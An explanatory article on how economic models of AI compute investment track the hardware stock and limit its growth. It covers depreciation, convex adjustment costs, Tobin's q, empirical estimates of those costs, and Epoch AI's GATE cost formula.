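# Adjustment costs and construction lead times in models of AI compute investment

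## What does a compute investment model track, and why does it need a limit on speed?

A compute investment model is an economic model of how much computing hardware a society builds for artificial intelligence, and when. "Compute" means computing power. Training an AI system and running it for users both take large numbers of specialized chips, so economists need to project the hardware before they can project AI's effect on output or wages. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle (their spending on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings) at $155 billion in 2022 and, based on forecasts, about $755 billion in 2026.

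A compute investment model needs an equation that tracks the stock of hardware and a rule that limits how fast that stock can grow. The equation is simple accounting, but economists disagree about the rule, and the timing of everything else in the model depends on it.

### Stocks and flows

The compute stock is all the AI hardware installed at a given moment, while new hardware is a flow, the amount added over a period. Published figures mix the two freely. In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated a stock in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which found that the world had accumulated the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the unit of account, so a chip that performs twice as many operations per second counts as two. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, describes a flow when it reports that the computing power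 of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year.

The law of motion connects them. Next year's stock equals this year's stock, less depreciation, plus new hardware:

$$Q_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,Q_t + N_t$$

Here $Q_t$ is the stock in year $t$, $N_t$ is the new hardware, and $\delta$ is the depreciation rate, the share of the stock lost each year to failure or obsolescence. For illustration, suppose owners start with 100 units, lose 25 percent a year and install 75 new units every year.

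| Year | Stock at start | Lost | New hardware | Stock at end | Gross growth | Net growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 75 | 150 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 150 | 37.5 | 75 | 187.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 187.5 | 46.9 | 75 | 215.6 | 40% | 15% |

The gross growth rate is new hardware divided by the existing stock, and the net growth rate is what remains after depreciation. Purchases never fall in this example, but net growth slows because a larger stock needs more replacement. It stops at 300 units, where the yearly loss of 25 percent equals the 75 units bought. The gross rate is the relevant one for questions about speed, because factories have to make the replacement chips too.

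Economists also use this arithmetic to estimate the starting stock of capital from investment. Wachter and Wachter had no direct count of AI capital before the boom, so they assumed that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced capital lost to depreciation. Dividing that by a depreciation rate of 25 percent gives a starting stock of $620 billion. They acknowledge that some of the spending went on warehouses and offices, so the true figure is smaller.

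### Depreciation

Hardware leaves the stock when it breaks or when running it is no longer profitable. Wachter and Wachter's annual depreciation rate of 25 percent corresponds to a useful life of four years. At that rate, an owner who stops buying has less than a third of the original stock after four years. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation model of AI investment, automation and economic growth, uses about 30 percent. Both rates are very high compared with those in older industries. Steel mills and rail tracks depreciated over 40 to 45 years, according to an analysis that Fortune (2026) reported.

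The evidence on how long chips last is thin. When Epoch AI counted Nvidia's working chips, it found average lifespan estimates ranging from three years to more than nine. The low estimate comes from a six-year study of 18,688 GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual type of AI chip). The high estimate comes from failures during the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s. Both include faults that did not necessarily disable the chip permanently, so chips probably last longer than these estimates suggest.

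This uncertainty about chip lifetimes matters little while the stock is growing fast. Epoch AI reran its count with average lives of three and nine years, and the stock grew about 2.3-fold a year in both cases. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old make up under 3 percent of all chips ever sold, so retiring them barely changes the total. A constant depreciation rate instead removes a quarter of all chips each year, including the newest, which probably overstates the physical loss in a young fleet. If growth stops, though, the fleet ages and its owners face the full cost of replacing it.

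Obsolescence is harder to estimate than failure because it depends on what other chips are for sale. *The Great GPU Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report from the spring of 2026, recorded a rise of almost 40 percent in the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. Most observers had expected the price to fall, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips compute more cheaply. Some customers renewed their H100 contracts through 2028. A shortage of new chips keeps old ones in service, so the depreciation rate that a modeller enters as a constant depends partly on how fast the industry can expand.

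The useful lives in company accounts are management's estimates, so they do not settle how long servers stay useful. The National Law Review reported that in 2025 Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers, while Meta lengthened the life it assumes. The investor Michael Burry argues for two to three years, rather than the four to six that cloud companies use.

### Dollars and computing power

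*GATE* converts dollars of investment into computing power using a factor $H$, the amount that a dollar of hardware buys. An H100 at about $30,000 performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second, or about $10^{18}$ operations a year for each dollar. New hardware in the law of motion is $N_t = H_t I_t$, where $I_t$ is the money spent. Wachter and Wachter measure their stock in dollars, so they need no such factor.

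$H$ changes a good deal. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar bought about 49 percent more computing power each year from 2023 to 2025. The gains were uneven, at about 6 percent a year until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling each year as Blackwell chips took over. Computing power sold grew 2.5-fold a year, so spending rose about 1.7-fold a year, ignoring that the two trends cover slightly different years. Chip counts are also a poor measure of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, rose by about 65 percent in number and doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. Part of a budget increase can also go to higher prices. In August 2026 Nvidia was reportedly about to charge over 15 percent more for its AI servers because memory had become scarce (Channel Insider, *Nvidia AI Server Prices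 Reportedly Set to Rise More Than 15%*).

A better chip raises $H$ only for new purchases; an old chip keeps the speed it had on delivery. The right depreciation rate therefore depends on whether the stock is measured in dollars or operations. If a dollar buys 49 percent more computing power next year, replacing today's stock will cost a third less, so the stock loses a third of its dollar value but none of its computing power. That obsolescence belongs in a dollar measure. *GATE* counts operations, but its 30 percent depreciation rate covers obsolescence as well as wear, so the model removes too much computing power each year unless owners actually switch off their older chips.

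### What happens without a limit

How much hardware would investors like to own? In the standard theory a firm keeps buying until the last dollar of hardware earns exactly what it costs to hold, which is the return that investors require plus the value lost to depreciation. With Wachter and Wachter's required return of 15 percent and depreciation of 25 percent, that dollar has to earn 40 cents a year. Each additional dollar earns less than the one before, so only one stock satisfies the condition. For a common form of production function it reads

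$$\alpha\left(\frac{z}{K^*}\right)^{1-\alpha} = r + \delta$$

where $K^*$ is the desired stock in dollars, $z$ is productivity, $r$ is the required return and $\alpha$ is capital's share of output, here one third. If productivity triples, the desired stock triples.

In a frictionless model, hardware costs the same however fast firms order it and all of it arrives by the next period, so this condition alone determines how much firms hold. The condition does not depend on the existing stock, so a firm far below its desired stock orders the entire difference at once. Suppose firms have the 100 units from before and their desired stock jumps to 300. In a normal year they bought 25 units to replace losses. Now they buy 225, nine times as many, since 75 of the old units survive. The year after, they need only 75, so purchases fall by two thirds.

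No industry can raise its output ninefold in a year. The one-year period is also arbitrary. If the model runs in quarters, firms close the same gap in three months and buy about thirty times the normal quarterly amount. As the period shrinks, the required speed of building grows without bound.

The frictionless model fails in the same way with real figures. Wachter and Wachter estimate that a jump in productivity raised the desired AI stock to about 2.7 times its starting value of $620 billion. Frictionless firms would have spent about $1.2 trillion in 2024 and about $420 billion in each of the next three years. The five companies spent $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, with about $755 billion forecast for 2026 and an estimated $1.09 trillion for 2027. The four-year totals match only because Wachter and Wachter chose the size of the jump to match them. They offer the frictionless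 version as a guide to orders of magnitude and say it will not match the timing. A forecast of AI progress that used its timing would have most of the hardware running years too early.

### Four kinds of limit

Modellers can slow the jump by adding an adjustment cost, which is the extra cost of expanding a stock quickly, on top of the ordinary price of the new capital. A family that wants a new kitchen by Friday rather than in three months, for example, pays extra for overtime, express delivery and a few mistakes. An adjustment cost is convex if each additional unit adds more to it than the last, so that doubling the speed more than doubles the cost. Firms that face a convex adjustment cost spread their purchases over several years because doing so is cheaper. The causes are both physical, such as scarce components, and organizational, such as the strain of training new staff while opening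 many sites at once.

Delay is a separate limit, because spending more money may not shorten it. A thousand apple trees take as long to bear fruit as ten. In AI, the lead time from the decision to build until the capital is in use can be long. Epoch AI estimates that building a gigawatt-scale data center, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, takes roughly two years. It also assumes three months between a chip's sale and its first use. Some of the lead time is physical, such as pouring concrete and making electrical transformers, and some is organizational, such as getting permits and negotiating contracts.

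Buyers cannot raise a hard ceiling on capacity by offering a higher price. SemiAnalysis reported in the spring of 2026 that customers had already booked all the rental capacity due to come online until August or September. A higher bid could win a place from another buyer, but it could not add chips that season. These physical ceilings are mostly temporary, because owners can build more plants. *GATE* also includes a permanent ceiling, which comes from the heat that computers give off. Usable computing power levels off near $2 \times 10^{38}$ operations a year no matter how much hardware owners install.

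Lack of money is the only purely financial limit. It may hold back a project that already has its builders, materials and permits. Technology companies long paid for much of their hardware with the cash their businesses generated, known as operating cash flow. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital expenditure of the five big spenders was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point they have to draw on savings or raise outside funding. Wachter and Wachter leave out this limit by assuming that financing adjusts without friction.

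Delays, ceilings and shortages of money can each become the binding constraint, the limit that determines the outcome, so that loosening the others changes nothing. If the electricity for a data center will not arrive for two years, a cheaper loan does not make it arrive sooner. A smoothly rising cost slows investment a little at every speed, not only when a limit is reached.

### Who decides

The same limits produce different paths depending on who chooses the investment. In Wachter and Wachter's model, firms choose it to maximize their own value. This assumption fits an industry in which five companies owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Such firms ignore benefits they cannot charge for, which makes them build too little. But they may also build too much if each expects to win a market that only one of them can have.

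*GATE* models investment as the choice of an imaginary planner who maximizes the welfare of a typical household over time, so the modeller doesn't have to guess how AI companies will compete. The resulting path is the best one available under the model's assumptions, and treating it as a forecast means assuming that markets come close to it. *GATE* has an optional setting for a planner who undervalues the wider benefits of research, which brings the path somewhat closer to what markets would produce.

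In other models, the modeller fixes the path in advance, so no one in the model chooses it. Extending the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales to 2030 would be one example. Wachter and Wachter do something similar from 2029, when the stock in their model closes one third of the remaining gap each year. With the invented numbers used above, the stock would go from 100 to 167, 211 and 241 units on its way to 300, and first-year purchases would be 92 units instead of 225. This looks far more realistic, but such a model cannot be used to find out what sets the speed, because the fraction is the same whether expected profits are modest or enormous, and whether chips are plentiful or sold out.

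## How do convex adjustment costs and Tobin's q slow investment, and how large are the costs?

A convex adjustment cost lets the modeller derive the speed of investment instead of fixing it in advance. Firms invest until the value of one more unit of capital equals the cost of installing it at their current pace. Better prospects raise that value, so firms invest faster until the rising installation cost matches it.

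### The rule for one firm

The usual cost function is quadratic:

$$C = I + \frac{a}{2}\,\frac{I^2}{K}$$

$C$ is the total cost of a year's investment, $I$ is the new capital valued at its ordinary price, and $K$ is the stock the firm already has. The first term is the cost of buying the capital, and the second is the adjustment cost. Dividing by $K$ scales investment to the firm's size, because adding 50 units strains a firm that owns 100 far more than one that owns 1,000. The parameter $a$ sets how steeply the adjustment cost rises. Its unit is years, because $I/K$ is a rate per year.

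If $a = 2$ years, a firm with 100 units of capital that buys 50 more in one year pays 50 for the capital and 25 in adjustment costs. Buying 100 units instead raises the adjustment cost to 100, so doubling the purchase quadruples the adjustment cost. Spreading the 100 units evenly over two years would reduce the total adjustment cost to about 42, ignoring depreciation.

What matters for the decision is the cost of the last unit, which is the derivative of $C$ with respect to $I$:

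$$\frac{dC}{dI} = 1 + a\,\frac{I}{K}$$

Marginal q is the value to the firm of one more installed unit, divided by the ordinary price of that unit (here 1). As long as $q$ exceeds the cost of the last unit, buying another adds to profit. The firm therefore stops where

$$q = 1 + a\,\frac{I}{K}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{I}{K} = \frac{q-1}{a}$$

With $a = 2$ and $q = 2$, the stock grows 50 percent a year before depreciation and 25 percent after depreciation of 25 percent. If $a$ were 4, the same $q$ would give growth of 25 percent before depreciation, and the stock would stay constant.

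In this version, replacement purchases also incur the adjustment cost, so a firm needs a $q$ of 1.5 to keep its stock constant when $a$ is 2 and depreciation is 25 percent. Many economists subtract the depreciation rate from $I/K$ before squaring, so that only net growth incurs the cost and $q$ settles at 1. A $q$ of 1.5 then implies rapid growth in the stock.

### The path after good news

The rule needs a value for $q$, and that value comes from expected earnings. In continuous time,

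$$(r+\delta)\,q = F_K + \frac{a}{2}\left(\frac{I}{K}\right)^2 + \frac{dq}{dt}$$

The left side is what a unit worth $q$ must earn each year to cover the investors' required return $r$ and depreciation $\delta$. On the right, $F_K$ is the extra output from the unit. The middle term is how much the unit reduces adjustment costs, since a given order costs less to install when the existing stock is larger. The last term is the change in the unit's value.

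Expected future events can therefore change investment today. Wachter and Wachter point out that investment in their frictionless model depends only on the chance of a productivity boom in the next period, whereas with adjustment costs the whole anticipated path matters. A firm that expects a surge in demand three years from now starts building early, because adding the same capacity more quickly later would cost more.

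Consider again the firms with 100 units whose desired stock jumps to 300 because productivity has permanently tripled. With the same required return, depreciation rate and capital share as before, and $a$ set at 2 years, the two equations together give this path:

| Years after the news | Stock | Marginal q | Gross growth rate | New hardware per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 1.50 | 25% | 25 |
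| 0 | 100 | 2.58 | 79% | 79 |
| 1 | 150 | 2.10 | 55% | 83 |
| 2 | 190 | 1.87 | 43% | 83 |
| 3 | 221 | 1.74 | 37% | 81 |
| 5 | 260 | 1.61 | 30% | 79 |
| Long run | 300 | 1.50 | 25% | 75 |

Purchases triple at once, whereas frictionless firms would have raised them ninefold. The gross growth rate is highest on the first day and then falls, because each new unit makes the next one less valuable. Purchases rise slowly for about a year, because the falling rate applies to a growing stock, and then decline as the stock nears its desired level. Actual AI spending, by contrast, has accelerated.

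Along this path, the firms close between 25 and 30 percent of the remaining gap each year. If $a$ were about 1.5 years, they would close one third of the gap each year near the end of the path, which is the fraction that Wachter and Wachter assume from 2029. Their assumption is thus a reasonable approximation of a modest adjustment cost, but a higher required return or a different production function would change the fraction that firms choose.

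### How two theories became one

Leendert Koyck set out the fixed-fraction rule for investment in 1954, before economists had a good reason for it. In 1963, Robert Eisner and Robert Strotz derived this kind of gradual adjustment from a profit-maximizing firm whose costs rise ever more steeply the faster it adjusts. Robert Lucas's *Adjustment Costs and the Theory of Supply* (1967) extended the idea from the firm to the industry and worked out how competitive firms respond to a lasting shift in demand, a change in how fast demand is shifting, and new input prices.

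Tobin (1969), in *A General Equilibrium Approach To Monetary Theory*, made investment depend on the ratio of the market value of capital to its replacement cost. If the stock market values a company's assets at more than it would cost to build them again, it is profitable to build more. Tobin's ratio is called average q because it divides the value of the whole firm by the replacement cost of its whole capital stock, and it is useful partly because anyone can look it up.

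During the 1970s economists saw that the two theories described the same decision. A firm with adjustment costs invests until the marginal cost of investing faster equals the marginal value of installed capital. Michael Mussa showed this without uncertainty in 1977, and Andrew Abel extended the result to include uncertainty in 1983, as Abel and Eberly (1994) recount. The rule is hard to apply because it requires marginal q, which nobody can observe, while stock market data measure average q.

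Fumio Hayashi proved in 1982 that marginal $q$ equals average $q$ under two conditions. The first is that the firm takes all prices as given and has constant returns to scale, so that doubling every input doubles output. The second is that the adjustment cost doubles when both $I$ and $K$ double, as it does in the quadratic formula. A firm that is twice as large and invests twice as much then has twice the cash flow every year and is worth twice as much. Its value is proportional to its capital, so the last unit of capital is worth the same as the average unit. An economist can therefore divide market value by replacement cost and use the result in the investment rule.

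### Do AI firms meet Hayashi's conditions?

Econbrowser's *q-theory in a Time of AI* lists the conditions as Robert Chirinko summarized them in a 1993 review: perfectly competitive markets, constant returns in production and adjustment, one type of capital, and investment decisions largely separate from the firm's other real and financial decisions. None of these conditions fully holds for the large AI investors.

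The assumption of competition fails most clearly, since five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. A firm with market power earns a profit on its existing units that it could not earn on an additional one, because selling more would lower its price. That profit is included in the firm's stock market value, so average q exceeds marginal q. *Tobin's q, Economic Rents, and the Optimal Stock of Capital*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, argues that when firms earn such rents on existing units, changes in the capital they want need not track even changes in marginal q.

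Constant returns are doubtful too. A company that has trained a model can serve ten times the customers without training it ten times, while the best sites for data centers are limited. In Wachter and Wachter's model, doubling capital with productivity unchanged less than doubles output, and that alone creates a wide gap between marginal and average q. At the desired stock, the last dollar of capital earns the required 40 cents a year, so marginal q is 1. But capital's share is one third, so the average dollar earns $1.20 a year. Replacement takes 25 cents of that, and the remaining 95 cents a year, discounted at 15 percent, is worth about $6.33. Average q is therefore about 6.3, even though the firm does not want to grow. An economist who put 6.3 into the rule with $a = 2$ would predict gross growth of 265 percent a year.

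Hayashi's result assumes that all capital is of one kind, but a data center combines chips that lose value in a few years with buildings that last for decades. Intangible capital, which includes software, trained models, data and staff knowledge, is a harder problem. Investors pay for it when they buy shares, but the replacement cost of servers and buildings excludes it, so the ratio of market value to replacement cost looks high even if the physical capital is worth no more than it cost. Researchers are also slow and expensive to recruit, so a firm has at least two inputs that it cannot adjust quickly, and Hayashi's result allows for only one.

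The separation of investment from finance held fairly well while the big companies paid for hardware out of their own cash flow, but it is weaker now. Wachter and Wachter cite a $50 billion financing program that Oracle launched in February 2026 and sized for the next fiscal year's construction. If a firm's plans depend on its borrowing terms, marginal q is no longer enough to explain its investment.

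Most of these failures push average q above marginal q, though their size is anyone's guess.

### The 2025 reading

Econbrowser put the q of American nonfinancial corporations at close to 2 in the second quarter of 2025, against about 1.5 at the peak of the dot-com boom. Taken literally, with $a = 2$, that would mean corporations as a whole wanted to add 50 percent to their capital in a year. Actual investment was nowhere near that rate. Wachter and Wachter, drawing on Pantheon Macroeconomics, report that corporate equipment investment would have been negative without AI spending.

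Intangible capital might explain part of q's high value. Econbrowser adjusted for it by regressing q on the stock of intellectual property products, which covers research and development and software, and taking the residual. The adjusted figure was 1.35 in mid-2025, below the 1.54 of early 2000. Econbrowser warns against concluding that the market is less stretched than in the dot-com years, because the stock of intellectual property has risen so steadily that the adjustment amounts to subtracting a straight line. Statistical tests cannot rule out that q wanders without returning to any trend, in which case its distance from a fitted line means little.

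Even a perfectly measured Tobin's q for the whole sector would not isolate AI, because it averages cloud companies with supermarkets and airlines, and Amazon's market value covers warehouses as well as servers. Several explanations also fit a high q equally well, including high expected profits on new data centers, monopoly profits on old businesses, unmeasured software and overvaluation. Only high expected profits on new capital would justify faster building.

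Rental prices come closer to the marginal value of compute because they are prices for the chips themselves. At the $2.35 an hour that SemiAnalysis recorded for an H100 in March 2026, a chip rented around the clock brings in about $20,600 a year. Dividing by the 40 percent a year that covers return and depreciation gives a value of about $51,000, or 1.7 times a purchase price of $30,000. The true ratio is lower, because the rent also has to pay for electricity, staff, networking and a share of the building. The calculation is crude and assumes that current rents last.

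### Who bears the cost of speed

The quadratic formula does not explain why investing faster costs more. Hamermesh and Pfann's *Adjustment Costs in Factor Demand* (1996) distinguishes costs inherent in changing an input from slow adjustment caused by a shortage of the input. Economists usually call the first internal and the second external.

Internal adjustment costs arise inside the firm, for example when installing equipment interrupts work or new staff take up experienced colleagues' time. Edith Penrose built a theory of the firm on such costs in 1959. She argued that only people who already know a company can plan its expansion and absorb new managers into it, so the existing team limits how fast the company can grow, however much money it has. In a study of large computer systems, Harumi Ito, Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein counted production knowledge and unwritten work routines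 among the things a business has to adjust along with its machines.

External costs arise in the market. One small firm can double its server orders without changing the price, but when every firm does so, suppliers pay overtime, bring old equipment back into use and raise their prices.

Entry by new firms can relieve internal adjustment costs. Each new firm brings its own managers, so ten companies can together build faster than one. Wachter and Wachter estimate that xAI and four specialist providers of AI computing (CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda) spent about $38 billion in 2025, up from $17 billion the year before. Their spending grew faster than that of the five giants, which rose 69 percent, but was only a tenth as large. Entry does not relieve external adjustment costs, because new firms join the same queue for chips and transformers.

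Internal costs and suppliers' costs also differ in who loses. Suppose firms add 50 units to a stock of 100 with $a = 2$. If the cost is internal, firms pay 75, of which 50 is for the units and 25 is lost time and effort. If the same formula instead describes the suppliers' costs, every unit in a competitive market sells at the cost of the last one, which is 2, so buyers pay 100. Suppliers still spend 75 and keep the other 25 as profit. A planner maximizing social welfare would count only the 75 and treat the profit as a transfer, but a company deciding whether to build has to count the full 100. Published capital expenditure also includes the higher prices, whereas most internal costs are wages and lost sales that aren't identified as adjustment costs.

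### What economists have estimated

The most direct way to find $a$ is to regress firms' investment rates on their average q, because the slope should be $1/a$. Early regressions typically gave slopes of a few hundredths. A slope of 0.05 implies that $a$ is 20 years. At that value, a firm with gross growth of only 10 percent would spend as much on adjustment as on the capital itself, which few economists believed.

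Much of the huge estimated adjustment cost is probably an artefact of measurement error in q. *Estimating Marginal Q* (2016) notes that researchers widely use average q because marginal q, like any shadow value, is not directly observable. Random error in an explanatory variable flattens the regression slope. If half the variation in measured q is noise, the estimated slope is half its true value and the estimated adjustment cost is double. Timothy Erickson and Toni Whited tested this explanation in 2000 with estimators that use features of the data such as skewness to separate true q from the error. After they removed the error, q explained investment well, and the apparent influence of cash flow, which many researchers had read as a sign that firms were short of money, disappeared.

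Another method estimates adjustment costs without stock market data. If a firm times its investment well, it shouldn't be able to raise its profit by moving a machine's installation from this year to next, or the reverse. That condition links capital, output and prices in successive years, and it includes adjustment costs as the extra cost of concentrating investment in one year. Hall (2004), in *Measuring Factor Adjustment Costs*, applied it to annual data for broad American industries and found "relatively strong evidence against substantial adjustment costs" for both capital and labor. Hall also concluded that these costs explain little of the large swings in corporate value relative to replacement cost. If so, a high q is poor evidence that building quickly is expensive. Annual industry data could hide costs that firms face over a few months or at a single site, and Hall examined aggregation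 over time and across producers as possible sources of error.

Plant-level data raise a different objection. If costs were purely convex, firms would invest a little every year and almost never do nothing. Cooper and Haltiwanger (2006), in *On the Nature of Capital Adjustment Costs*, studied about 7,000 large American manufacturing plants that operated continuously from 1972 to 1988. The average investment rate was 12.2 percent a year, but investment was very uneven. Capital barely changed in about 8 percent of plant-years and rose by more than a fifth in 18 percent, and those bursts made up about half of all investment.

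Cooper and Haltiwanger then simulated plants under several kinds of cost and looked for the parameters that best reproduced the data. Besides convex costs, they included a loss when a plant sells used equipment and a nonconvex cost that doesn't depend on how much the plant installs, such as the disruption from stopping a production line. A nonconvex cost encourages a plant to wait and then invest all at once. A mixture of these costs fitted the data best. Convex costs alone could not reproduce the idle years or the strong response of investment to large changes in profitability.

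This may not matter much for a model of a whole economy. When Cooper and Haltiwanger added up their simulated plants, a model with only convex costs tracked total investment reasonably well, though it did worse at turning points. Thousands of plants invest in different years, so their bursts of investment average out. AI investment may be less smooth because a handful of companies account for most of it, and they build in units as large as a gigawatt campus. One postponed project can therefore show up in the total.

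In some macroeconomic models, adjustment costs depend on the change in investment rather than on investment relative to the capital stock. Raising investment from 50 to 100 units a year is then expensive, but keeping it at 100 adds no adjustment cost. Groth and Khan (2010) estimated these costs for 18 American manufacturing industries and found them far smaller than macroeconomic models assume.

### Do suppliers raise their prices?

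External costs should show up in the prices of capital goods. Tax changes can test this, because a subsidy to buyers raises demand without directly changing how hard the goods are to make. Goolsbee (1997), in *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, found that a 10 percent investment tax credit raised equipment prices by 3.5 to 7 percent, so suppliers captured roughly a third to two thirds of the benefit. The effect lasted several years and was largest for goods with long order backlogs and little competition from imports. The wages of workers who made capital goods also rose. The implied short-run elasticity of supply was around 1, so suppliers delivered about 1 percent more for each 1 percent rise in price.

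Later work undermined this result. Whelan (1999) argued that tax incentives had coincided by chance with increases in equipment makers' costs. After controlling for those costs, Whelan found no relationship between tax incentives and prices. House, Mocanu and Shapiro (2017), in *Stimulus Effects of Investment Tax Incentives*, reproduced Goolsbee's finding with the original data, but the effect shrank when they used revised data and when they added more years. In their own data, which cover 30 types of equipment and 20 types of structure from 1959 to 2009, a subsidy worth one percentage point raised purchases of equipment by about 2 percent and domestic production by about 1 percent, with no reliable effect on prices.

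Foreign factories supplied the rest. Imports of capital equipment grew from less than 5 percent of American equipment investment in 1967 to more than half in 2015, so American buyers could expand quickly by importing. A model of the global compute stock cannot assume this extra supply, because the world as a whole cannot import.

The highest estimate of the elasticity of investment supply, between 10 and 20, comes from House and Shapiro's *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives*. They studied bonus depreciation, a tax break of the early 2000s that let firms deduct part of the cost of certain assets immediately, by comparing assets that qualified with assets that did not. Prices did not move as the theory predicts. House and Shapiro suggest that either the adjustment costs were internal to firms, so price indexes would not record them, or the price data were too poor to show the change.

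To convert an elasticity into a value of $a$, suppose the ordinary gross growth rate is 10 percent, a little below the average for the plants Cooper and Haltiwanger studied, and only growth above that rate is costly. The elasticity at the ordinary rate is then $1/(0.10a)$. Goolsbee's figure implies that $a$ is about 10 years, while House and Shapiro's range implies half a year to one year. This difference barely matters for an industry growing at its usual pace, but it matters greatly for AI, where Wachter and Wachter's spending figures and depreciation rate imply gross growth of about 84 percent in 2026. The last column below extends each estimate to that rate.

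| Evidence | Implied $a$ | Cost of the last unit at 84% growth, relative to its ordinary price |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on q with a slope of 0.05 | 20 years | 16 |
| Goolsbee, supply elasticity of 1 | 10 years | 8.4 |
| House and Shapiro, supply elasticity of 10 to 20 | 0.5 to 1 year | 1.4 to 1.7 |

No one is paying eight or sixteen times the ordinary price for AI servers, so either adjustment costs are at the low end of the estimates or the quadratic formula fails when investment is this fast.

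### When the stock nearly doubles every year

All these estimates measure a slope near ordinary growth rates. Economists chose a quadratic cost function because it is easy to work with and approximates almost any smooth curve over a narrow range. Far outside that range, the true cost could be much higher than the quadratic predicts if suppliers run out of spare capacity, or lower if builders learn to repeat one standard design. GATE's cost function is steeper than a quadratic, but ordinary investment data cannot confirm that choice either.

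The bursts at single plants reach high growth rates, but they provide little evidence about external costs in a boom. A factory that doubles its machinery in a year orders from suppliers whose other customers are mostly not expanding much, whereas firms all order at once when a whole industry doubles its stock. Goolsbee's finding about backlogs and imports supports this distinction. Suppliers may meet extra demand for a typical capital good at a steady price, as the later studies suggest, but AI chips have a long backlog and very few alternative makers, the conditions in which Goolsbee found the largest price increases.

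A temporary tax break gives a chip supplier little reason to build a new factory, but a boom that it expects to last gives it a strong reason. The supply of chips should therefore respond more over five years than over one. A single constant $a$ will tend to understate adjustment costs in the first year of a boom or overstate them in the fifth.

Dividing by $K$ may be the most serious weakness. Because the cost depends on $I/K$, a firm that has doubled its stock can double its purchases at no higher cost per unit. This makes sense for internal costs, since a larger company has more experienced people to train new staff, but much less sense for external ones. Those should depend on orders relative to suppliers' capacity, because a chip plant's output does not rise just because its customers own more chips. In a slowly growing industry, customers' stock and suppliers' capacity grow together,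 so the choice of divisor hardly matters. It matters in AI because the stock of chips can double long before anyone finishes a new fab.

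## How does GATE charge for rapid growth of compute, and does its calibration hold up?

GATE applies the quadratic adjustment cost described above to ordinary capital, such as factories and offices, and a much steeper one to compute hardware. Epoch AI chose the steepness by judgment. The default settings imply that the growth of the compute stock over the past few years would have been prohibitively expensive.

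### The cost formula

In *GATE*, the spending needed to add new hardware is

$$I_Q = \frac{Q}{\chi\, a\, H}\left[\left(\frac{a\, I_q H}{Q} + 1\right)^{\chi} - 1\right]$$

As before, $Q$ is the compute stock and $H$ is the computing power a dollar buys. $I_q$ is what the new hardware would cost at its ordinary price, and $I_Q$ is what it costs with the adjustment cost included. The adjustment timescale $a$, in years, and the exponent $\chi$ determine how fast costs rise.

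The formula is easier to read in terms of the gross growth rate, $x = I_q H/Q$. The replacement value of the whole stock is $Q/H$ dollars, and dividing spending by that value gives

$$s(x) = \frac{(1+ax)^{\chi} - 1}{\chi a}, \qquad \frac{ds}{dx} = (1+ax)^{\chi-1}$$

Here $s$ is a year's spending divided by the value of the stock, and the derivative is the cost of the next unit relative to its ordinary price. When growth is very slow, $ax$ is close to zero, so the next unit costs little more than the ordinary price. With $\chi = 1$ there is no adjustment cost. With $\chi = 2$ the formula becomes $x + ax^2/2$, which is the quadratic cost.

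For compute, GATE's defaults are $\chi = 4$, $a = 2$ years and a depreciation rate of 30 percent. For ordinary capital, the cost is quadratic, $a$ is 1 year and depreciation is 6.5 percent. The two sets of defaults give very different bills:

| Gross growth rate | Compute: spending ÷ value of stock | Compute: cost of next unit | Ordinary capital: spending ÷ value of stock | Ordinary capital: cost of next unit |
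|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.69 | 4.1 | 0.35 | 1.3 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 200% | 78 | 125 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose the world's AI hardware is worth $100 billion. Adding $30 billion of hardware in a year costs $69 billion, adding $100 billion costs $1 trillion, and adding $200 billion costs $7.8 trillion.

At the pace in the first row, purchases only offset depreciation. Owners therefore pay more than twice the ordinary price for replacements even when their compute stock never grows, and the next chip costs four times its ordinary price. For ordinary capital at its own replacement pace, the next unit costs only 6.5 percent more than its ordinary price.

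Extra money adds little hardware when compute is already growing fast. Spending rises with the fourth power of $1 + ax$, so doubling the budget multiplies that term by the fourth root of two, an increase of about 19 percent. The gain in hardware is larger when growth is slower. Doubling the budget buys 44 percent more hardware when the gross growth rate starts at 30 percent, and 24 percent more when it starts at 200 percent. Once growth is already very fast, multiplying the budget by 100 raises the growth rate only a little more than threefold.

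The adjustment cost applies only to hardware, so there are two ways around it. GATE tracks "effective compute", the hardware stock multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Far below the heat limit, effective compute grows at

$$\frac{\dot C}{C} = x - \delta + g_S$$

where $g_S$ is the growth rate of software efficiency. By default this starts at 70 percent a year and slows as software approaches a ceiling 10,000 times its starting efficiency. A planner who merely replaces worn-out chips thus still has rapidly growing effective compute. Better chips also help, because a higher $H$ lowers the replacement value of the existing stock and makes any given budget larger relative to it. GATE starts $H$ growing at 27.5 percent a year, well below the 49 percent that Epoch AI later estimated for 2023 to 2025.

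### Where the parameters come from

In the model's documentation, Epoch AI bases the default timescale $a$ on how long it takes to build a fab. John VerWey studied 635 fab projects from 1990 to 2020 and found that getting from construction to production took between 1.6 and 2.2 years, depending on the region. Epoch AI infers that chipmakers can expand substantially in just under two years without extreme costs, so it sets $a$ at 2 and allows a range from 1 to 4.

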